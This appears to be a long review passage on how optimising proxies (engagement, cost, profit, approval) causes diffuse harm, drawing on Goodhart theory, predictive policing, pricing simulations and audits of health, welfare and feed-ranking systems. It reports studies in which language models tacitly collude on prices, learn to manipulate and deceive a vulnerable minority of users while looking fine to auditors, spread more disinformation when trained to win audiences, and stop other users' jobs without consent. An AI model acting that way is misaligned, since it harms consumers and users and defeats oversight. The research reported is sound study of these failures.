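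When harm is diffuse, the remedy's hardest requirement to meet is that the owner sees the whole state at every check, including everything the proxy omits. Owners usually omit things because they are hard to measure, so the remedy seems to assume that the original problem is already solved. It may still be workable, since a company that cannot measure well-being for every post could run a careful survey twice a year. But someone has to make the check in time. Robodebt's administrators lost tribunal cases for years without treating the decisions as a check on the method.

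Another remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything outside the proxy. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, and in the model, combining this rule with regular updates leads to the best possible state. David Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) gives a reason to doubt that such a rule would work in practice: a system that misunderstands the effects of its actions will also misjudge which things it is leaving alone.

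### Four ways a measure and its goal come apart

Proxies can also fail in ways other than omission. Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model of each of their four mechanisms, and each mechanism has familiar examples in society.

In the *regressional* case, the measure is the goal plus random error. Suppose a school admits pupils by an exam score that combines ability and luck, and that the two vary equally. A pupil who scores 20 points above the average will typically have ability only 10 points above it. The admitted pupils are therefore less able than their scores suggest, but still more able on average than pupils chosen by lottery. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI, describes this as apparently the easiest form to correct, because a statistician can estimate how much of a high score is luck and discount it.

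*Extremal* failures are harder to foresee. A school finds that pupils who do up to an hour of homework a night learn more than those who do none, so it sets four hours, and the pupils lose sleep. The school may have fitted too simple a rule to data from the ordinary range, as the video company would if it tested only between one hour and five. Or the relationship between homework and learning may change beyond some point, and then even a perfect description of the ordinary range would be misleading beyond it.

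*Causal* failures arise when the intervention itself breaks the link. Coaching pupils in exam technique raises their marks on one test but makes those marks a worse guide to how they would do on another. Manheim's later essay gives a more serious example, China's campaign to kill birds that ate crops. The birds also ate other pests, so killing them changed the relationship between birds and harvests on which the policy relied. Manheim adds that the worst effects of such mistakes may become obvious only after a long delay.

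The story usually used to illustrate *adversarial* failure is probably untrue. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this case, in which the reward gives people a new aim, from one in which people who already had aims of their own learn what the authorities measure and exploit it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional case does not seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection has some merit for a study of harm, because random error alone makes a policy less effective than it looks but does not make people worse off. In Robodebt, the errors did harm because each one was a bill sent to someone who did not owe the money.

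### Inferring what people want from what they do

So far, welfare has been given by a known formula. Companies have no such formula for their users and have to infer what people want from their behaviour. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, compare this to commanding a submarine without being able to see out. The commander has only the time sound takes to return, and needs a theory of how sound travels through water to turn this into distances. Turning clicks into preferences likewise requires a theory of how preferences produce clicks. An *inversion problem* is any task whose goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record.

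Their main example is a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner likes Doritos but cannot stop eating them, so keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders more of them, in larger sizes. It has predicted its owner's behaviour correctly and made the owner worse off. More detailed data on what the owner eats would improve the prediction but would not reveal that the owner regrets eating the Doritos.

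The problem also affects systems that imitate experts. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program trained on their diagnoses will also learn from those they made when tired, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues know of no medical system that accounts for fatigue.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn the idea into a formal model of a feed. After each item, the user's judgement wants to continue with probability q. Separately, each item tempts the user's impulsive side with probability p, and the user then goes on to the next item regardless of judgement. An item is worth v on average while judgement still wants to continue and nothing afterwards, and each item takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the expected results are

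items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and no temptation, the user views ten items and their welfare is 5. The company separately tries two changes, each of which raises the average session to 13 items. One keeps the content interesting for longer (q rises to about 0.92), and welfare rises to 6.5. The other makes the content more tempting (p rises to 0.75), and welfare falls to 2, because the user spends three items' worth of time wishing to leave. The company cannot tell from session length whether it has helped or harmed the user.

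If the company keeps adding temptation, sessions lengthen to 15 items, at which point the user's welfare reaches zero. Any further increase makes the visit not worth starting, and a user who foresees this quits. Because sessions had been getting longer until then, the company has no warning that its most engaged user is about to leave.

The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, so the harm does not depend on greed. If tempting items are also more enjoyable, a moderate amount of temptation can raise welfare before a larger amount lowers it.

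*The Inversion Problem* suggests some partial solutions. Reading an article to the end or commenting on it is usually more deliberate than clicking, so a large gap between clicks and these measures can show where people are acting on impulse. A company can also survey a small sample of people about what they value and apply the pattern to everyone else. Both methods need a numerical theory of impulse, which psychology mostly lacks.

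### From individual predictions to collective harm

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) proposes an explanation for how a harm could become larger than the sum of individual regrets, which neither the pantry nor the feed model explains. Functional misalignment is a systematic mismatch between the behaviour a system predicts and the human goals the predictions are meant to serve. Lerman says it is not a prediction error. A feed that predicted every click correctly could still have the problem, and greater accuracy could make it worse.

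On this account, quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered choices and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system trained on behaviour therefore learns mostly from them. It then shows people more of what provokes such reactions, and their responses become its new training data. Finally, millions of people go through this process and also supply each other's content. Users who see that angry posts attract attention write angrier posts, which reach other people's feeds, and everyone may come to believe that the other side is more hostile than it is. The harm is then societal as well as collective in Smuha's sense, because it can reach people who do not use the platform.

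Lerman's clearest evidence comes from MusicLab, an experiment in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that got an early lead became more visible and so gained more downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but they differed from run to run, and quality predicted success poorly. No program was predicting anyone's tastes, so a simple ranking and a feedback loop were enough to make popularity a poor measure of quality.

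The step from there to political hostility or teenage depression is much less certain. Lerman's framework has no equations for working out how strong a feedback loop must be before it does harm, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health. The first two steps are plausible on the existing evidence. The third could be true in general and still explain little of the polarisation in any particular country.

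Lerman also disagrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about the solution. In their model, a proxy that included everything people value, correctly weighted, would be safe. Lerman argues that adding terms for diversity or stable preferences to an engagement score cannot protect them, because the feedback loop itself erodes them, and that society must limit optimisation itself. Lerman does not prove this, and a designer who could predict the loop's effects could in principle include them in the objective, although nobody can yet do so reliably.

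### When a proxy is safe

The theorem suggests that a proxy is safe if it includes everything important, if the program optimises it only mildly, or if the owner corrects it quickly. Recent work complicates the first two conditions.

Neth objected earlier in 2026 that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that ignore some goods completely, whereas a real proxy might take account of everything in a simplified form. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues respond to this objection and find that even proxies of that kind can be disastrous. In a separate model, they use the example of a railway junction with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. A proxy could value the other three settings exactly as people do but rate the collision highest. It would be right about 75 per cent of the settings, yet a perfect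 optimiser would choose the collision every time. They prove that such a proxy exists, but don't show that any ordinary training method would produce it.

They therefore favour limiting optimisation, for example with a *quantiliser*, a program that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of options rather than taking the single best. In the weekend example, picking at random from the 10% of possible divisions with the most video gives an average welfare of 1.25. That is poor, but welfare can fall without limit under a program that maximises viewing. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes replacing the single proxy with several, each with its own threshold for acceptable loss. A threshold on time with friends would work like the three-hour floor that held welfare at 3.04.

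Strong optimisation is sometimes harmless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the measure is very wrong. Thin-tailed errors are distributed like human heights, with almost no extreme values, while heavy-tailed errors include a few enormous ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that are related to the goal. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, pushing the measure up keeps raising the goal. With a goal variance of 2, an error variance of 1 and no link between them, each extra unit of the measure eventually adds about two-thirds of a unit to the goal. The measure becomes almost useless for ranking the best options against each other, but choosing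 by it still raises the goal.

Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. If they are unrelated to a thin-tailed goal, optimising the measure further stops improving the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, so the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises. A feed would resemble this case if the posts with the most replies got them by being worthless and infuriating. Nobody knows how common such errors are in practice, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies to find out.

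A small mistake in a proxy can have a disproportionate effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a constructed case in which a program gets a little credit for a step towards its goal. Suppose a job centre's program scores 100 points for placing someone in lasting work, which takes 100 weeks, and 5 points for every week in which the person has an interview. A placement averages 1 point a week and endless interviews average 5, so the program never places anyone.

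In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most published cases of systems exploiting a badly specified objective have been benign, and that designers could usually fix the objective. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe, but that limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results. "Benign" here means only "not catastrophic", so it could easily include a feed that wastes two minutes of everyone's day.

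These theorems show that optimising a proxy can harm people, and must do so under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Real programs rarely optimise to the limit, because budgets run out, companies change their formulas and laws set minimum standards. Users can also leave a feed, and in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model this means that a user who judges the feed correctly does not expect to be worse off for visiting, whereas people who received Robodebt letters could not opt out.

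## Simulations and laboratory experiments with learning systems

Researchers can test such theories by building a small artificial world, letting a program pursue a measure in it, and recording what happens to outcomes the measure leaves out. They can then rerun the same world with one setting changed, which is impossible with a real institution such as a welfare agency. Such experiments are therefore good for showing that a mechanism can work and which conditions produce it. But the size of an effect in a simulation is a poor guide to its size elsewhere, because researchers usually leave out people who complain, rivals who change tactics and regulators who step in.

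### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where to send patrols. It is meant to put officers where crime happens, but the records cover only the crimes that somebody noticed, and officers notice more crime in the places they patrol most.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied PredPol, a program that several American cities used to direct police patrols. They ran its published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the locations it chose with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data. The program would have sent a disproportionate share of patrols to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac added simulated crimes to the data at the chosen locations, as if patrols had discovered them, the program chose those locations more and more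 often.

PredPol's makers have defended it by saying that the algorithm uses no data on race, according to The Markup (2021), but it used none in the simulation either. The estimate of drug use is easier to dispute. HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked, replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the second result does not depend on the estimate. Even if the records were representative at first, the extra crimes discovered in the chosen places would soon make them unrepresentative. Oakland's police considered PredPol but turned it down, as Motherboard reported in *Minority Retort*, so the simulation does not describe what happened to anyone there.

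In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model predictive policing as drawing balls from an urn. Suppose a town has one officer and two districts, A and B, with the same amount of crime. The urn starts with six balls for A and four for B, which represent the crimes on record. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. The officer has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime in either district, and each discovery adds a ball for that district to the urn.

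On any given day, the chance of a new ball for A is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 per cent, and the chance of a new ball for B is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 per cent. The new records therefore tend to arrive in the same 6 to 4 ratio as the old ones. After one new ball, A's expected share is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

which is what it was before. The data seem to confirm that A has more crime, but they only reflect where the officer went. A day in A reveals nothing about B, so no amount of discovered crime can be relied on to correct the starting ratio.

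Individual runs drift away from 60 per cent by chance. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting numbers, six and four. A ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols in about one run in six, and B ends up with more than half in about one in four. The error varies less between runs when the history is longer. If the urn starts with 600 balls and 400, A's share will almost always settle between 57 and 63 per cent.

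Unequal crime rates make the result worse. If the officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to B. Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the officer is, so including them reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

To correct for this, the program discards some of the discovered crimes, and it discards a larger share from the district the officer visits more often. When the urn holds 6 balls for A and 4 for B, the program keeps 40 per cent of the discoveries in A and 60 per cent of those in B. The daily chance of a new ball is then 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 for A and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 for B, which is 2.4 per cent in both cases. After 1,000 new balls, the urn will hold roughly 506 balls for A and 504 for B.

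Ensign and colleagues tested the original and corrected urn models on the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime. Based on estimated drug use, the busier district should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. The original model sent every patrol there, while the corrected model settled near the right share. The correction also worked on PredPol's own algorithm, although the predictions remained noisy. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one district, they will find more crime there for the same underlying amount, and the correction may fail.

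### Programs that set prices

In pricing experiments, the program optimises for profit, which is the firm's actual goal and not a proxy. But a market is supposed to serve buyers too, and profit is a reasonable proxy for that only while sellers compete. If they stop competing, many buyers each pay a little more, and none of them can see what the competitive price would have been.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms selling similar products. Each firm left its prices to a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table of scores, one for each price it could charge in each situation. A situation here is the pair of prices that the firms charged in the last period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each period, the program updates one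 of them:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

where α sets how fast the program learns and δ, which was 0.95, is the weight it gives to the future. At first it picks prices at random, and it gradually shifts to those with the highest scores. Nobody tells it to collude, and the two programs cannot communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale from 0 per cent (ordinary competition) to 100 per cent (a monopolist who owned both firms). Across a wide range of settings, the programs reached between 70 and 90 per cent.

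To check whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other then cut its own price, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. The cut lost money for the firm that made it in more than 95 per cent of cases. Profits fell close to the competitive level when the researchers removed the programs' memory, which made retaliation impossible, or made the programs short-sighted, which made it irrelevant. The high prices therefore seem to have depended on the threat of retaliation, as they do when human sellers collude tacitly.

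With four firms, the figure was still 56 per cent. The weak point is that the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, although prices began to rise much earlier. That many periods would take about 19 months at one price a minute, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in charge of both firms in the same simulated market. They told each copy to maximise long-run profit and showed it prices from the last 100 periods. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed profit than when they mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. Each copy also wrote notes for its next turn. When the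 researchers replaced these notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model charged more.

A February 2026 repeat of the experiment with GPT-5.2 produced an average price of 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. The effect extends beyond prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market between themselves.

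Both firms in the GPT-5.2 test used the same model and instructions, but real competitors may not. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using versions of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They told "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
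| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most kinds of difference reduced the effect, as did adding a fourth or fifth competitor. A difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Fish and colleagues had also found prices above the competitive level when the two firms' instructions differed, so the disagreement is mainly about how much of the effect remains.

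The newest work suggests that small technical choices can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. In such a market, most older learning programs drive prices down close to cost. Language models that set a price every period, after reading the full history of both firms' prices, kept prices high. When the models instead saw a summary of their own profits and chose a range of prices for the next 25 periods, competition pushed prices down. A regulator who read only the instructions given to a model could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

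These experiments show that software can keep prices high without any agreement between its owners. They do not include a competition authority or new firms attracted by the high profits. Finding out what shoppers have paid requires data from real markets.

### Systems that change the people they measure

The simulated shoppers in these markets have fixed tastes, but a system that recommends videos or posts may also change what its users like. One way it can get more clicks is by making their tastes easier to satisfy.

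In a hypothetical example, a user clicks on 60 per cent of science videos and 50 per cent of conspiracy videos, but after being shown ten conspiracy videos would click on 80 per cent of them. A program that maximises the chance of the next click recommends science videos, which would get 60 clicks per 100 videos. If the program instead maximises total clicks over 100 videos, it recommends conspiracy videos, because they get 5 clicks from the first ten and 72 from the other 90, a total of 77. Planning further ahead improves the program's performance on its objective, but also rewards it for changing the user's preferences.

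Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to detect such changes before a system goes into use. They train a model to predict how users' preferences would shift under a given recommender, and compare the predictions with shifts they consider safe. One standard is the preferences the user had at the start. By that standard, the 100 conspiracy videos count as only 50 clicks, so science is again the better recommendation. This standard would be too strict on its own, because people also come to like opera or chess by being shown more of it. A second standard is therefore what the user would have come to like if the recommendations had been random.

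In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, recommenders trained with a penalty for unwanted shifts stayed closer to these standards than recommenders without one. The method needs a model of how preferences lead to clicks, so it faces the inversion problem from the theory of proxies. They accept that no one can check such a model against people's true preferences, only against their behaviour.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for actions that score well. The score was approval from simulated users, like the approval real users give with a chatbot's thumbs-up button. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this won approval.

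The most important result for diffuse harm came when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate these users while behaving properly with the rest. In a service with a million users, 2 per cent would be 20,000 people. An auditor who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of missing every vulnerable user, and the average quality of the answers would also look good. The harm is scattered, as it was with the wrongful debts, but here a learning program found the victims itself.

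Williams and Carroll set the share of vulnerable users and simulated their reactions, so the study cannot show how many real people a chatbot would manipulate. Researchers need records from deployed chatbots to estimate that number.

### Competition between optimisers

A company might want to avoid these methods but fear losing customers to a rival that uses them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second form of training, the model also learned to predict the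 audience's comments.

The models had instructions to be truthful. The table gives the percentage of texts that a third language model flagged as harmful before and after the second form of training.

| Type of harmful text | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
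| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten figures rose. The paper's most striking number is a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's posts. After training, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5 per cent of comparisons. Llama's posts also became more popular after training, but they contained less disinformation.

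El and Zou tested one result on people by showing them pairs of product descriptions. The participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent), so at least part of what the models learned from a simulated audience also works on humans.

It is less clear that the pressure to win caused the dishonesty. After the simpler form of training, Qwen's sales pitches won almost exactly half of their comparisons with the untrained model's, but the share containing misrepresentations rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent. It is hard to blame competition for an increase in falsehoods that brought almost no extra sales. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen pitches would have shown how much of the change came from the extra training alone.

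No rival responded to the better pitches, so the experiment did not include the race to the bottom that El and Zou warn about. Buyers also could not return products. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In a real shop, some customers would notice, and American law forbids deceptive selling.

Sometimes several systems harm the people they work for. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as booking an appointment. In each of their 77 scenarios, users' requests competed for something scarce. The scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for changes to shared software. The researchers compared a single agent that served all the users with a team of agents, one for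 each user.

The teams did worse than a single agent in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 30 per cent for separate agents that could message each other and 7 per cent for those that could not. In the group orders and bookings, a single agent met a user's special request about twice as often as a team did. A user whose job was unfinished in the morning could not have known that a different arrangement could have completed twice as much work.

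Most of this had causes other than selfishness. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, but the runs where this happened usually had better overall results. In group orders, an agent often completed the purchase before reading a message about another user's needs. The study is therefore weak evidence that pursuing one user's goal too hard hurts the group, and better evidence that a shared resource suffers when no agent is responsible for it.

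Additional instructions also largely fixed the problem. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. A single agent without those instructions succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time. A clinic can impose such rules on its own booking system, but when strangers' agents share a resource, there may be nobody with the authority to impose them.

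## Audits that compare a system's measure with its purpose

Finding out how a real system treats people requires data from that system. In an *algorithmic audit*, outsiders or the operator systematically test what a deployed system does. In most of the audits below, the auditors collect the system's scores for many people or posts, measure the intended goal separately, and check whether cases with equal scores are also equal on the second measure.

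The weak point is the second measure, which is usually just another proxy that the auditors have reason to trust more.

### Health care: cost in place of illness

American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help such as a dedicated nurse and quicker appointments. Places are limited, so many organisations use software to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one such product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They did not name the product, but journalists identified its maker as Optum, part of the same group as the insurer UnitedHealth.

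The system was meant to find the patients who most needed extra care, but it was trained to predict the cost of each patient's care. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained scores and medical records for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one university hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45 per cent.

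The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an audit that checked only its cost predictions would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues also measured illness, by counting each patient's active chronic conditions and looking at test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Among patients who scored at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

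The reason is that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they found it harder to get care and doctors treated them differently. If a white patient with four conditions costs $10,000 a year and a Black patient with the same four costs $8,200, then at that rate the Black patient would need almost five conditions to get the same score. The program produced this gap without using race as an input.

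To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers repeatedly replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with the sickest Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers also trained three new models on the same records, changing only the label. Each row of the table describes the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores from one model.

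| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

If a hospital switched from the first label to the third, the patients it selected would account for somewhat less of its future spending and considerably more of the illness among its patients, and the share of those selected who were Black would nearly double. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined cost with health reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

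The count of chronic conditions is imperfect because it includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap was larger. The audit established that the software distributed extra help unfairly, but not how much this damaged anyone's health, which depends on how much the extra care helps. In 2020 Amy Finkelstein and colleagues published a randomised trial of one intensive programme in Camden, New Jersey, with 800 patients who were often in hospital. Within 180 days, 62.3 per cent of those in the programme were back in hospital, compared with 61.7 per cent of those outside it. Other programmes may work better.

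Regulators have taken up the study's main point in the seven years since it was published. New York's insurance and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth about the product within days of publication. In 2022 California's attorney general asked hospitals across the state which decision-making software they used and how they had tested it for bias. A federal rule issued in 2024 gave hospitals and insurers that receive federal money until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by tools that support decisions about patients, but it did not specify which label to use.

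### Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated many of those with the highest scores. An investigation could involve a home visit and questions about bank statements. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and published an audit, *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, with the magazine *WIRED* in 2023.

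The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including the length of their last relationship and a caseworker's opinion of how well they could persuade others. It had learned from 12,707 earlier investigations. The label recorded whether investigators had found a breach, but did not separate deliberate fraud from an honest mistake on a form. The journalists changed one characteristic at a time and recalculated the score. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise the score. By then the city had suspended the system, after its audit office warned in 2021 that it could produce biased results.

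Lighthouse Reports could show what raised a score, but neither it nor the model's developers had a good way to measure fraud among people the city had never investigated. As in the urn model of police patrols, the records described only the people officials had already chosen to look at. A city could estimate the true rate by investigating some recipients at random, but that would put innocent people through an investigation.

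Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its system, Smart Check, scored new applications and flagged those that seemed to need a closer look. The city used only 15 characteristics, left out nationality, gender and age, chose a model whose workings staff could inspect, and paid outside consultants to check it. The city spent about €500,000 on the project. In June 2025 Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project using the city's data and internal documents.

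The first version of Smart Check, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. Developers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which largely removed the difference in tests. In 2023 Amsterdam ran a pilot on about 1,600 real applications, and this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants for investigation than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding the ones who needed investigating. The city ended the project that November.

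The city deserves credit for testing the system before relying on it, which neither Rotterdam nor the tax office in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did properly. But its fairness tests mainly compared error rates between groups, to check whether the burden of mistaken investigations fell equally on them. The tests were based on the assumption that past investigations were a sound guide to which applications deserved one. Obermeyer and colleagues had questioned whether the label itself measured the right thing.

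Sometimes the law states a system's purpose, which gives an auditor a firmer standard than a second proxy and makes it possible to count individual failures. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the software that stops the benefits of jobseekers who fail to complete required tasks. A change in the law in April 2022 had given officials a choice about whether to cancel a payment, so they had to consider the person's circumstances. Nobody updated the software, which went on to cancel the payments of 964 people automatically before the agencies paused the practice in July 2024.

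### The comparison with human decision-makers

An audit that compares a system with its intended goal will nearly always find a gap. For someone deciding whether to use the system, a comparison with people doing the same job may matter more. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, caseworkers went on deciding whom to investigate, and they can be biased too.

The best-known evidence that they may do it worse comes from American bail hearings. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) covers more than 700,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had to decide whether to release each defendant before trial, and New York law said they were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

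A fair comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the program choose the riskiest of these to jail, until it had jailed as many defendants as a stricter judge would. The outcomes of the remaining defendants were on record because the lenient judges had released them.

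They estimated that the program could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in missed dates. Judges had released about half of the defendants in the riskiest 1 per cent. The program could achieve these gains while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed.

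These are calculations from old records, and judges in a real court might ignore the program or overrule it in the wrong cases. Judges may also legitimately care about more than missed court dates, such as whether a defendant has children to look after. The program still did better when the researchers tried several other outcomes, including violent crime, but they could test only what the records contained.

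The result is a good reason not to treat a flawed score as proof that a human should take over, but the choice of label is still just as important. At Obermeyer's hospital, doctors could put forward patients the score had missed, but they corrected only a small part of the racial gap, and changing the label corrected much more. In both studies, a program with a well-chosen label did better than experienced professionals.

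### How X scores a post

For feeds, auditors can start with a published formula. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the weighted sum by which X ranks posts as

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is its weight. In 2023 the weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, the repost and the like stayed at 1 and 0.5, and copying a post's link was now worth about 20.

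Suppose a user might see two posts by strangers. One provokes a political argument, and the other is a photograph of a rescued dog. The example leaves out all other actions.

| | Quarrel | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply | 8% | 3% |
| Chance of a repost | 1% | 8% |
| Chance of a like | 4% | 60% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 1.11 | 0.785 |
| Score with the August 2026 weights | 0.43 | 0.53 |

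With the old weights, the post about the quarrel scores 0.08 × 13.5 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 1.11 and comes first. With the new weights, its replies contribute 0.40 and the post about the dog comes first. The quarrel ranks above the dog only when the reply weight is above 7. However, if the quarrel had a 12 per cent chance of a reply, it would score 0.63 with the new weights and still come first.

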